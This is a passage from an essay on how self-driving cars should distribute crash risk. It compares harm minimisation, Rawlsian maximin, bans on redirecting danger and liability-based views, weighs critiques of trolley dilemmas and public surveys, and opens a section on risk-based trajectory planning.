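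Another problem with adding up harms is that enough trivial harms can outweigh a serious one. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or cause a rock slide that destroys a thousand empty parked cars. He thinks the driver should cause the rock slide, and he would count only harms that are serious enough relative to the worst harm at stake. This makes no difference in the emergency above, where every harm is a death. In ordinary traffic, it would mean that no number of short delays could outweigh a serious injury that is certain to happen. Its implications are less clear for a one-in-a-million chance of injury, which people routinely accept to save a few minutes.

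### The worst-placed person

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also asked people to choose principles without knowing who they would be, but he expected them to be much more cautious than Harsanyi did. From behind this "veil of ignorance", they would look first at how the worst-off person would fare, because they might turn out to be that person. The American philosopher Derek Leben turned this idea into a procedure for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, developed it further:

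1. For every path, estimate each person's risk of death from the speed and angle of the collision and from how well protected the person is.
2. Rate each path by the highest risk that anyone faces on it.
3. Choose the path with the lowest rating.
4. If two paths tie, compare the second-highest risks, then the third-highest, and so on.

The fourth step turns maximin into what economists call leximin. Without it, a car facing two paths with the same highest risk could pick the one that was worse for someone and better for no one.

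Leben thinks morality exists to let self-interested people cooperate, so a good rule must be one that even the person who does worst under it could accept. In the emergency, the cyclist could object to a risk of 0.38 because nobody's risk would be that high if the car drove towards the wall. The passenger could object to the wall too, but that objection is weaker, since somebody would face a higher risk on either of the other paths. Adding up the risks leaves out this comparison between individuals.

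Maximin usually protects people outside the car, because they are more exposed. Leben describes a 2008 crash in Florida in which a car slid on standing water into a bus shelter and killed a 72-year-old man. A computer might have been able to steer away. Swerving would have been dangerous for the driver, but with a seat belt and airbags she would still have been at lower risk than he was. Few people would disagree with maximin in this case.

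A second invented case is much harder for Leben. Eleven people are in danger, and the car has two paths:

| Path | Risk to each of ten people | Risk to the eleventh | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 3.00 |
| B | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Maximin selects path A, because the highest individual risk of death is 0.30 on path A and 0.31 on path B. If the ten risks on path A are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is 97% on path A and 31% on path B. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people would have a 27% risk of death on path A and less than 3% on path B. A self-interested person behind the veil therefore seems very unlikely to choose A.

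The philosopher Geoff Keeling has criticised the step from Rawls to maximin. Rawls was distributing "primary goods" such as liberty and income, which people want whatever else they want. Survival is plausibly one of these, but Keeling doubts that a chance of survival is. If he is right, the people in Leben's version are choosing between gambles. Keeling also relies on a standard assumption of decision theory, that a small enough chance of the worst outcome need not outweigh a clear improvement. People who cross a quiet road to collect a large prize accept this assumption, but maximin would rule out crossing because they could be killed. Rawls himself recommended maximin only for unusual choices in which people had little idea of the probabilities, whereas people behind Leben's veil can work out the odds by counting those in danger.

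Leben replies that numbers do matter, but only when the losses are equal. If the ten people also faced a risk of 0.31, the highest risks would tie, the second-highest would be 0.31 on one path and 0 on the other, and the car would protect the ten. Under this rule, though, the car endangers ten people when their risk is 0.30 and protects them when it is 0.31. No planner can estimate the risk of death that precisely, so a slight error in a speed reading could determine whom the car endangers. Treating risks within five percentage points of each other as equal would give the right answer in this case, but the car's choice could then change just as abruptly when the difference passed five points.

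A more promising repair is to give higher risks extra weight without giving them absolute priority. For example, the planner could square each risk before adding them. In the second case, path A then scores 0.90 and path B about 0.10, so the car protects the ten. In the first emergency, braking scores 0.25, the cycle lane 0.14 and the wall 0.10, so the car still heads for the wall. This keeps the appeal of Leben's view and avoids its worst result. However, Rawls's argument gives no reason to square the risks rather than cube them, and the choice of power determines how many people at lower risk it takes to outweigh one person at higher risk.

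### People who were in no danger

Many people would object to both the total and the maximum because the cyclist was safe until the car turned. Hübner and White think a car must not draw uninvolved people into a crash, even to reduce the number of deaths. For instance, it should not drive into a roadside café to save its passengers. They would minimise harm only when choosing among people who are already involved.

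Hübner and White give two possible justifications. The first is Foot's explanation of why the surgeon may not kill, which is that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. On this reading, an uninvolved person is anyone who would be unharmed if the car took no action. Foot's point about the tram driver is an obvious objection, but Hübner and White reply that the software's designer is more like a bystander deciding whether to divert a tram. This seems doubtful, because the company built the car and sent it out on the road, whereas a bystander had nothing to do with the tram.

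The second justification comes from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson and does not depend on that comparison. She varied the trolley problem so that the five people on the main track were railway workers, paid extra for a risk they knew about. The person on the side track was having a picnic there because the mayor had invited him and promised it was safe. Thomson argued that if the mayor controls the switch, the picnicker has a stronger claim on him than the workers do, and the mayor should let the five die. On this reading, people are uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe where they were, did not choose to enter traffic and gain nothing from driverless cars.

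Hübner and White do not choose between the two readings, but the choice matters for the cyclist. On the first reading, she is uninvolved and the car must not hit her. On the second, she has arguably entered traffic and accepted its dangers, so harm minimisation applies and the car may swerve into the cycle lane. Someone sitting in a café is uninvolved on both readings.

The British philosopher Rob Lawlor defends a firmer rule, that a car should not swerve in a dilemma if doing so puts anyone else at risk. He accepts for the sake of argument that a bystander may divert the trolley, but argues that cars are different. In one of his examples, a woman runs across the road and gets clear of an approaching car's lane. Five friends who followed her are still in its path, and another has stayed on the pavement. The car could save the five by hitting either the woman or the friend on the pavement.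 If these were three railway tracks, there would be no reason to prefer one side track to the other. On a road, mounting the pavement seems much worse, because people are entitled to be safe there. Lawlor extends this protection to people on crossings and traffic islands, and to anyone else who is where they are allowed to be, such as a cyclist in a cycle lane.

Lawlor also applies the rule to risks of death. He thinks it would be wrong for a surgeon to save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy visitor without consent, even if the procedure had only a 1% chance of killing the visitor. Likewise, he thinks a car may not impose a 1% risk of death on a person in a safe place. He accepts only negligible risks, but does not say how small a risk must be to count as negligible. The wall would impose a risk of 0.05 on the cyclist, so his rule excludes it as well as the cycle lane.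 If the limit were slightly above 0.05, the risk to the cyclist would no longer rule out the wall. Hübner and White's combination of a ban and harm minimisation would then favour the wall over braking, since its total is 0.45, compared with 0.51 for braking.

The objection to Lawlor's rule is that it would require braking even if braking were almost certain to kill the pedestrian and swerving carried a 2% risk for the cyclist. Intuition does not clearly support the rule even for pavements, since most drivers in Bergmann and colleagues' simulator were willing to mount one to save two people. Lawlor's best reply is that safe places also have benefits outside emergencies, because people can walk to work or let a child ride to school knowing where cars will not go. Hübner and White add that human drivers can more easily anticipate a car that stays out of certain areas than one that recalculates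 the best outcome every moment. These are good reasons for a strong presumption against swerving, but they don't seem strong enough to justify near-certain death for one person to spare another a 2% risk.

Braking is also the safest path for the passenger, at 0.01. Lawlor regards the inside of the car as another safe space, so under his rule the car would not sacrifice its passenger to save a pedestrian who had stepped into the road. Leben notes that a Mercedes-Benz manager caused an outcry in 2016 with the much blunter advice to "Save the one in the car". A rule against swerving will often have the same result, and a carmaker might well prefer to defend that rule as respect for people on the pavement.

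The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio draws on the legal doctrine of necessity, which excuses or justifies breaking a law to avoid a greater evil. Because courts have had to decide real emergencies, he hopes their decisions can guide people who disagree about moral theory. Courts clearly favour life over property. In 1974, for example, a court sided with a lorry driver who had damaged someone's property to avoid a collision. Courts are much more reluctant to allow killing. In 2000, judges permitted the separation of the conjoined twins, which would kill one of them, but that child would soon have died anyway, her body was preventing her sister's survival, and the judges could consider the case in advance. None of this is true of the cyclist, so the doctrine gives little support to swerving into her.

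In *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions*, Keeling replies that Santoni de Sio's answer does not produce the consensus it is meant to. A utilitarian who thinks the law is wrong to protect one person rather than several has no reason to build the same mistake into a car. Court decisions are more useful for predicting what a company could defend in court than for getting people to agree on moral rules.

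### Whoever created the danger

None of these rules depends on why the pedestrian was in the road. Kauppinen thinks the pedestrian's reason for being there can decide the case, and he imagines two accidents that differ in little else. In the first, three drunk students race each other home, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where a man is walking back to work. In the second, three marathon runners make the same kind of jump because a misleading sign has sent them off a course they reasonably believe is closed to traffic.

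Harm minimisation gives the same verdict in both cases, to hit the one person instead of the three. Kauppinen agrees about the runners but not about the students. The students made it necessary for someone to bear a risk, and he thinks it would be unfair to pass the cost of their fun on to a stranger. He does not say that they deserve to die. His claim is that they have lost their right not to bear the danger, or in his terms are "liable" to it, which is compatible with being pleasant young people who made one mistake. A person becomes liable by meeting three conditions:

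1. The person could have known that the action created more than a negligible risk of such a situation.
2. The person could have done something else without unreasonable cost.
3. The person acted voluntarily.

The runners fail the first condition, and people fleeing from a gunman would fail the second. In the emergency with the cyclist, a pedestrian who had recklessly run out would meet all three conditions, so the car should brake and leave the risk with the pedestrian. If the pedestrian was crossing carefully on a green light, the passenger may have the weakest claim to protection.

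Kauppinen's most controversial conclusion is that the user of a driverless car should bear more of the risk than a bystander, even when the user is not at fault. He imagines Jerry, whose well-maintained driverless car goes out of control and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry is not to blame, but he chose to use a heavy, fast machine near unprotected people and knew that such machines occasionally fail. That makes him slightly liable, and Janey not at all. If Jerry were driving, morality might not require him to give up his life, but the programmer is a third party with no reason to favour him. Because Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that he and Janey should share the risk. The car could run a lottery with perhaps a four-fifths chance of endangering Jerry and a one-fifth chance of endangering Janey.

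The German philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that someone in Jerry's position did only what other users do and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can remove blame without removing liability. He compares users to managers, who share responsibility for what their staff do.

The comparison fits an owner better than a robotaxi passenger, who has no more control over the car than a bus passenger has over the bus. If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, someone who takes one instead of driving reduces the danger to others, although someone who walks reduces it further. The company probably bears more responsibility for the risk than the passenger, since it chose the software and earns the fare. But the company is not in the car, so no manoeuvre can shift the risk of death to it, though it can be made to pay compensation afterwards.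 Kauppinen's principle therefore picks out the most responsible person among those a manoeuvre can put at risk, and that person may bear little responsibility.

The principle is also hard to apply in practice, because a car would have to tell the drunk students from the lost runners in a fraction of a second. Kauppinen thinks present and near-future cars can't do this, and sees that as a reason to restrict them where they mix with people. He mentions a compromise in which humans take over in such places, but concedes that there would probably be more accidents. Waymo's crash record suggests that there would be many more injuries. To make up for them, human drivers would have to be extremely good at judging recklessness and would have to use that skill in emergencies.

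### Whether age, caution or fault may count

The theories agree most about social status, race and sex. Leben excludes these facts because they do not affect how likely a person is to survive a collision, and he thinks the Moral Machine measured prejudice by asking about them. Someone who wants to minimise harm could argue that a surgeon's death leads to further deaths, but a car that acted on this would need to know people's jobs and would make everyone's safety depend on their social usefulness.

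Age is more difficult because it could count in two opposite ways. Older people are more fragile, and if an impact at a given speed is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a 30-year-old, both harm minimisation and maximin steer the car away from the older person. Age then counts in the same way as the lack of a seat belt, because it makes the collision more dangerous. But a 30-year-old has more years left to live, so if the planner counts years of life lost instead of deaths, the car may steer away from the younger person.

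Supporters of counting years of life argue that death takes more from a child than from someone of 80. Favouring the young also seems less discriminatory than favouring one sex or race. Everyone who lives to be old was once young, so a rule that favours the young could treat people alike over their whole lives. But an older person may value the rest of their life as much as anybody does, and the rule would put them in extra danger on every trip. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) presents the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu's objection that such calculations treat people as "featureless and identical" units, and measure the amount of harm but not its character, including whether it is discriminatory.

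Leben thinks that people behind the veil could agree to count the years of healthy life each person has left, but he calls this "skating on thin ice" for a follower of Rawls. He suggests multiplying each person's chance of survival by those years. Combined with maximin, this can have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose that a child has 70 years left and an older person has five:

| Path | Child's chance of survival | Older person's chance of survival | Expected years kept | Expected years lost |
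|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 63 and 2.5 | 7 and 2.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 14 and 4.5 | 56 and 0.5 |

If the car maximises the smallest number of years kept, it takes path B, which gives the older person two more expected years than path A and the child 49 fewer. If it minimises the largest number of years lost, it takes path A. Both versions protect the worst-placed person, so anyone who wants age to count would also have to say whether "worst-placed" means keeping the fewest years or losing the most.

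A related complaint is that cars would penalise people for being careful. If one motorcyclist would have a 40% risk of death in a collision and another, without a helmet, a 60% risk, both harm minimisation and maximin send the car towards the one with the helmet. Leben replies that such dilemmas are so rare that nobody would be safer without a helmet, which is convincing. He also denies that the car targets anyone, since it only selects the path on which the worst-placed person does best. Finally, he says that whatever people would choose behind the veil is fair by definition, but this last argument will satisfy only someone who already accepts the procedure. Kauppinen's principle does not help the careful rider much either, because the other rider did not create the emergency by leaving the helmet at home.

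Breaking a traffic rule is a better candidate, because it may well have caused the emergency. The Ethics Centre describes a human driver playing "chicken" with a driverless car by driving straight at it on the wrong side of the road. It would be absurd for the car to endanger its own passengers to protect him, and the centre suggests that harm minimisation may need to take account of who is acting legally. But legality is only a rough guide to responsibility. The lost runners were somewhere they should not have been, and so is a four-year-old who chases a ball. In another of Lawlor's examples, a motorcyclist jumps a red light with a passenger on the back. The passenger has done nothing wrong, but the car cannot hit the motorcyclist without hitting the passenger too.

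Courts weigh fault more carefully than a car could. Santoni de Sio cites an English case in which the judges found a pedestrian who had crossed against the lights 80% responsible for his injuries, and the driver had to pay for the rest. The judges had time to examine the evidence, and they were deciding about money. Lawlor's rule gives fault some influence without the car having to assess anyone's fault. If cars brake and stay in their lane, people who step in front of them will usually bear more of the danger than people who wait. However, that includes the four-year-old, who is not at fault. Some governments have already made part of this decision by banning the use of personal traits in cars' decisions.

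### Acting without an agreed theory

Nobody has shown that any of these theories is correct, and autonomous cars are already on the road. Franziska Poszler, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich quoted by Presseportal, says that relying on traditional theories alone led to a "dead end", because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. Her group and others have written software that combines several principles, which requires deciding how much each one counts.

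Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right even when the facts are known. Suppose a regulator is 40% confident in harm minimisation, 30% in maximin and 30% in the ban on redirecting danger. The simplest policy is to act on the most likely theory, which means swerving into the cycle lane, but the regulator then ignores a 60% chance that this is the wrong choice.

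Another policy compares the paths in pairs. Harm minimisation ranks the cycle lane first, the wall second and braking last. Maximin ranks the wall first, the cycle lane second and braking last. The ban ranks braking first and, if a smaller breach is better than a larger one, the wall second and the cycle lane last. The wall therefore beats the cycle lane by 60% to 40% and braking by 70% to 30%. It wins even though only one theory ranks it first, because no theory ranks it last.

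Rankings leave out how serious each theory considers a mistake to be. For a harm minimiser, choosing the wall over the cycle lane costs an extra 0.05 expected deaths, which is regrettable but small. For someone who believes in the ban, swerving into the cyclist is close to killing her. To include this, the regulator could give each path a number of penalty points under each theory, multiply the points by the confidence in that theory, and add them up. Let harm minimisation give one point per percentage point of total risk, maximin one per percentage point of the highest risk, and the ban k points per percentage point of risk redirected to the cyclist:

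| Path | Weighted penalty | With k = 1 | With k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Swerve into the cycle lane | 27.4 + 11.4k | 38.8 | 141.4 |
| Swerve towards the wall | 27 + 1.5k | 28.5 | 42.0 |

The car heads for the wall if k is below 5.6 and brakes if k is above it. If the ban is absolute, k has no upper limit, and even slight confidence in the ban would rule out both swerves. The regulator cannot derive k from harm minimisation, under which redirecting a risk is not a special wrong, or from the ban alone, which does not specify how many deaths it would be worth allowing to avoid one breach. The regulator therefore has to choose k on other grounds, and at these levels of confidence that choice determines whether the passenger or the pedestrian bears most of the risk.

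## Are crash dilemmas the wrong place to start?

The regulator's problem in the last section came from one invented emergency, with three paths and an exact risk for everyone on each. Many engineers and philosophers think such emergencies are a bad starting point, both for surveying the public and for applying a moral theory. They give several reasons, often without separating them, so a reply to one may not answer the others. For example, evidence that dilemmas do happen would not establish that studying them is useful.

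### Whether cars meet them

Engineers mostly object that the dilemmas don't occur. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said that its cars had "yet to encounter one of these problems" in millions of miles, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'*. His colleagues thought that if a car ever did, somebody had already made a mistake. In August 2026 David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, went further and called the problem a myth. The French motoring site Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* summarises the argument as saying that a driverless car could not, in theory, end up unable to prevent an accident, but expresses doubt with "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

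Twohig's claim is wrong if taken literally, because other drivers still run into the back of Waymo's cars and no planner can stop a lorry from crossing the centre line. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) reports a more careful version from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that a car going fast enough to face a dilemma is unlikely to have the control to choose, and that dilemmas are unlikely at speeds low enough for a meaningful choice.

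Rough arithmetic shows why this is plausible in towns. Suppose the tyres can either slow the car or push it sideways at 8 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for dry tarmac. A car travelling at v metres per second then needs v²/16 metres to stop. Moving two metres sideways, about the car's own width, takes 0.7 seconds, during which it travels 0.7v metres forward.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 m sideways |
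|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 6 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 10 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 20 m |

At speeds up to about 41 km/h, the car can stop for anyone it could have steered around. At 100 km/h, it can't stop in time for a person who appears between 20 and 48 metres ahead, but it can swerve to avoid them. In that range, a choice between victims is possible, at least in theory.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that even then the car should not swerve. Given how little it will know about the outcomes, and how tyres behave, braking in a straight line is always the least risky option. A tyre has limited grip, and whatever it uses for turning it cannot use for braking:

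(braking)² + (turning)² ≤ 8²

Suppose a car doing 50 km/h has someone 10 metres ahead. If it brakes fully in a straight line, it hits them at about 21 km/h. If it uses 4.8 m/s² of its 8 m/s² of grip to turn, it has 6.4 m/s² left for braking. After the same 10 metres, it has moved two metres sideways and is still doing about 29 km/h, towards whatever is beside the lane.

That is a good reason to brake when each path endangers one person, but it doesn't show that hitting one person at 29 km/h is worse than hitting five at 21. "Always brake in a straight line" is itself a rule for crash dilemmas, close to Lawlor's, and anyone who adopts it has decided that the people in the lane will bear the danger.

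It is also hard to know how rare dilemmas are. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so one dilemma in every 12 billion miles would still mean about 1,000 a year. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have met an average of 0.02 dilemmas in the 271.3 million miles they had driven by June 2026, and its engineers could truthfully say they had never seen one. Even meeting none over that distance would be weak evidence that dilemmas are rare. If they came once in 90 million miles, which would mean more than 130,000 a year worldwide, Waymo's cars would still have a 5% chance of meeting none.

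Even if crash dilemmas are rare, a car will do something when it faces one. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, imagine a heavy truck suddenly veering into the path of a car with five passengers. The car can avoid the truck only by mounting the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly man. They think that designers who don't program cars for such cases knowingly give up a responsibility to control what happens in traffic. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, add that one such crash could have a massive effect on public opinion, because the press has covered the few driverless crashes far more heavily than other crashes. The rarity of dilemmas is a reason to spend more effort on ordinary driving than on dilemmas, but the car still needs a rule for handling them.

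### Planning, responsibility and risk

Nyholm and Smids accept that cars need programming for crashes, but think the trolley problem is a poor guide to it. The bystander at the switch decides alone, in seconds, whereas groups of people write a car's rules well in advance, for whole types of accident. Trolley cases also set aside legal and moral responsibility, which real crashes always raise. The bystander knows exactly what will happen, while designers have only probabilities. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* similarly argues that a car makes a sequence of decisions in a changing situation and never faces one black-and-white choice.

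*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a critic can't just list the differences between crash dilemmas and real driving, but has to explain which difference stops us from drawing conclusions about the road from judgments about the dilemma. The lack of responsibility doesn't seem to, because a philosopher can add it to the dilemma, as Kauppinen did with the drunk students and the lost marathon runners. The difference between a bystander and a planner matters more, because a rule changes how people behave and a single choice on a railway track does not. If cars reliably swerved away from anyone who ran into the road, more people might run into the road, and someone who considers one dilemma at a time will miss this.

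Nyholm and Smids emphasize risk most, and say that reasoning about it is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under uncertainty, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. He says trolley cases help only with the values. They show whether harm is all that counts, or whether it also matters that the car killed someone rather than let them die. The probabilities come from elsewhere, but nobody can calculate an expected value before deciding what is valuable.

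This reply is right about how bad the outcomes are, but some moral claims are about people's chances of being harmed. Suppose a car must kill one of two pedestrians. One program always kills the one on the left, and another chooses at random. One person dies either way, but many people would call the random choice fairer. Keeling can include this fairness in the value of the outcome, since he defines outcomes broadly enough to cover the kind of action that led to them. But a case in which everyone's fate is certain cannot show how much a fair chance is worth, or how small a risk must be before a car may impose it on a cyclist.

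Awad and colleagues defend simple crash dilemmas on practical grounds. A realistic crash has so many features that researchers could not tell which ones influenced an answer, or apply the answer to any other crash. They also argue that everyday driving involves the same trade-off as the dilemmas, but in how deaths are distributed across many crashes. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for driverless cars would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, and another would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs cut total deaths by 80%, but the second saves only one cyclist. The researchers concede that answers to crash dilemmas do not settle which program is better, and offer them only as a starting point for studying the question.

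### Crossings and right turns

Himmelreich thinks the debate is about the wrong situations. In *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, a Justice Everywhere interview about his paper *Never Mind the Trolley*, he says that philosophers have often followed an agenda set by public discussion, and that it is a mistake to treat crashes as a trolley problem. He argues in *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that the hard questions arise in mundane situations, such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and calls extreme cases a distraction. In mundane situations, designers have to specify an exact speed and distance, and a fleet then repeats the result on an enormous scale.

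Recent failures support him. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) describes headlines about robotaxis that have trouble near construction zones, pass a stopped school bus or hit a child who runs into the street. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo taxi collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London. According to *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...* (O'Malley, 2026), the taxi was leaving a queue of traffic to turn right, and the motorbike was coming the other way. Whoever was at fault, an autonomous car needs a rule for how large a gap to wait for before making a turn like this, and a larger gap protects motorcyclists but delays everybody in the queue.

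An earlier death, that of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, had even less to do with choosing between victims. A self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, hit her as she walked her bicycle in the street. As LaCroix recounts, the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or some other object, and its developers had not accounted for jaywalkers. A decision to account for them might have helped her, while a ranking of whose life to save would not have. That decision is also a moral one, although it looks technical.

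Himmelreich also thinks dilemmas invite the wrong kind of answer, a judgement about what is morally right. In his view, the behaviour of cars at crossings concerns everyone in a city, so its people have to agree on a balance between their competing interests. Keeling calls this the Wrong Question Argument and rejects it. The argument is sound as a point about authority, since being right about ethics does not entitle a philosopher or a company to impose a rule on a city. But moral argument is still needed, both to give people reasons to offer one another when they negotiate a compromise and to identify compromises that would be unjust even if nearly everybody accepted them.

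### Dilemmas as exam questions

LaCroix mainly objects to researchers using dilemmas to grade software. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset and a way of scoring a program against it. This works for recognising images, because a picture labelled "apple" normally does contain an apple. If the data are players' answers to the Moral Machine, the score measures only how closely a program agrees with the average player. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to use such dilemmas to verify that a program acts ethically. Part of the danger is that a company could call its car ethical for passing this kind of test if researchers come to accept it as the standard.

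LaCroix argues that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. Philosophers change the details of a case until people's intuitions change, then look for an explanation. They can conclude at most that if people have certain intuitions, a particular principle explains them.

Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, argues that Foot's tram case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that she never meant it as one. This seems correct. Foot more or less took it for granted that the driver should steer towards the one workman, and wanted to know why the judge's case is different. So LaCroix slightly overstates the point. Some trolley cases do have an answer that most people accept, which is why they are useful in philosophy.

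Keeling defends this philosophical use with a comparison from physics. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well. Similarly, he argues, a trolley case can isolate one moral property and show whether it makes a difference, even if no car ever meets the case. His example responds to Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas will not make cars better at it. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the crowd will die, but if it accelerates into the motorcyclist, only the motorcyclist will die. Keeling thinks it is morally permissible for the car to brake, so avoiding harm cannot be all that matters. He agrees that dilemmas will not improve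 the engineering, but says that is not their purpose.

The example is only as strong as the intuition behind it, and a committed harm minimiser will say that the car should accelerate. The Moral Machine's players gave Keeling little support, since they barely distinguished between deaths from swerving and deaths from staying on course. The comparison with physics also fails, because a physicist can test the gas law on a real gas, while we can test Keeling's verdict only against other moral judgments.

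### What the dilemmas leave out

The design scholar Nassim JafariNaimi argued in *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2018) that the choice between victims is false and hides the biases and power structures that make some groups more vulnerable in traffic than others. On this view, someone who really cared about road deaths would start by rethinking how people move around cities. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) makes a similar complaint about Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, who had been asked in an interview whether society would accept a death. The article questions why anyone would pull the lever "instead of just creating a future where no one dies at all".

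BBC Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* discusses a real accident in which a South African bus driver had to choose between two bad options. The bus overturned and three passengers died. Before turning to what the driver should have done, the article considers whether better maintenance, more careful driving or better road design could have prevented the accident. A crash dilemma leaves out these questions because it begins after the brakes have failed.

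Speed is the clearest example. In the calculation above, a car doing 50 km/h slows to about 21 km/h before hitting a person who steps out 10 metres ahead. At 30 km/h it stops with more than five metres to spare, so it needs no rule for choosing between passengers and pedestrians. A lower speed limit would therefore prevent many dilemmas. It would not remove every trade-off, since slower traffic makes journeys longer, and cars still have to drive on the streets that exist today. But people could weigh longer journeys against safety when they set the limit, rather than leaving a car to choose whom to harm in a crash.

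Awad and colleagues answer part of the charge that crash dilemmas are a distraction. They say social scientists can study dilemmas while engineers work on safety, and that no carmaker is likely to neglect safety in order to fund philosophy. This addresses the worry about engineers' time, but JafariNaimi and Streetsblog are worried about public attention. Awad and colleagues concede that they deliberately left out of the Moral Machine any option to drive more slowly and stop safely, because it would have let players avoid the hard choice. They also say that safe driving and appropriate speed are critically important to the wider debate.

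### Whether dilemmas mislead the public

Some critics think dilemmas do harm by giving people a false picture of what driverless cars do. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and supports it with a survey of 406 people. Each participant judged eight dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and about half had only 15 seconds for each. They could choose for the car to continue and hit the pedestrians or to swerve and put its passengers at risk, or they could say they had no preference.

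They wanted the car to swerve in 62.5% of cases and to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. The number of people and the traffic light both made a difference to how often they chose swerving:

| | Car has a red light | Car has a green light |
|---|---|---|
| More pedestrians than passengers | 81% | 66% |
| Equal numbers | 68% | 57% |
| Fewer pedestrians than passengers | 59% | 46% |

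The participant's role made no significant difference, unlike in Mayer and colleagues' experiments. Time pressure raised the share of swerves from 61% to 64%, and the effect was barely significant.

Participants then read six descriptions of driverless cars and rated how likely they were to use the car in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.56 for two neutral descriptions of what the cars can do, 0.43 for two that emphasised crashes, and 0.69 for two that described benefits and compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers. Tolmeijer and colleagues say all the descriptions referred to real situations in which the cars performed about equally well.

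This shows that people's willingness to use the cars depends heavily on what they have just read. Everyone read the descriptions in the same order, however, so it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having more information. The researchers also conclude that simplified dilemmas "give unrealistic expectations". That may well be true, but it is a conjecture, because everyone judged the dilemmas first, which left no group without them to compare, and the researchers did not ask what people thought cars would face on the road. Their recommendation to look for agreement on what cars must never do, instead of on the one right answer, does not depend on this conclusion.

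Awad and colleagues tested whether exposure to crash dilemmas makes people more negative about driverless cars. They compared people who already knew about the dilemmas with people who did not, and measured attitudes after a first encounter with one. They found no statistical evidence of such an effect. This is reassuring about trust, but it does not show how dilemmas affect what people expect the cars to do. Someone could like the cars as much as before and still come away believing that the cars rank pedestrians by age.

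### Surveys and theories

LaCroix's objection is strongest against surveys, and against software that developers train or score on survey answers. It affects moral theory only where philosophers defend a principle by appealing to intuitions about cases and then treat those intuitions as facts. The rarity of crash dilemmas is a weak objection to either method, because the public's answers can still help predict an outcry, and a terrible result in an imaginary case still counts against a principle.

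The objection about risk is a more serious problem for surveys than for moral principles, for a different reason. We can't work out how people would choose between risks from their answers about deaths that are certain to happen, which was already a problem for the voting system. A moral principle, however, can apply to cases beyond those that suggested it. We can use harm minimisation, for instance, to choose between options with any set of probabilities.

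The complaints about everyday driving and street design also apply to moral theory. Philosophers who test a theory only on crash dilemmas never have to decide how much travel is worth, because the car in a dilemma is already moving and cannot stop. If the car could stay parked, harm minimisation on its own would imply that it should, and so would maximin, because a parked car endangers almost nobody. The ban on redirecting danger doesn't settle how fast to pass a cyclist. Each theory needs a further principle about how much risk people may impose on one another to get around, which crash dilemmas cannot supply.

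## How can a fair distribution of risk be written into driving software?

Every trip puts other people at some risk, whether or not philosophers have agreed how much is fair. Some engineers have therefore written fairness principles directly into the cost function that the planner minimises. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) describes the planner that later work has built on or disputed. This planner generates and scores candidate paths in the usual way, but it also estimates the risk each path poses to every nearby road user, including the car itself, and limits how much risk a path may carry.

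### From a path to a risk for each road user

The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

A neural network predicts where each road user will be at each moment. Its prediction is a cloud of more and less likely positions (a two-dimensional normal distribution), and the probability of a collision, p, is roughly the share of the cloud that overlaps with the space the car will occupy. This accounts for uncertainty about what other people will do, but not for errors in the car's own sensors or steering.

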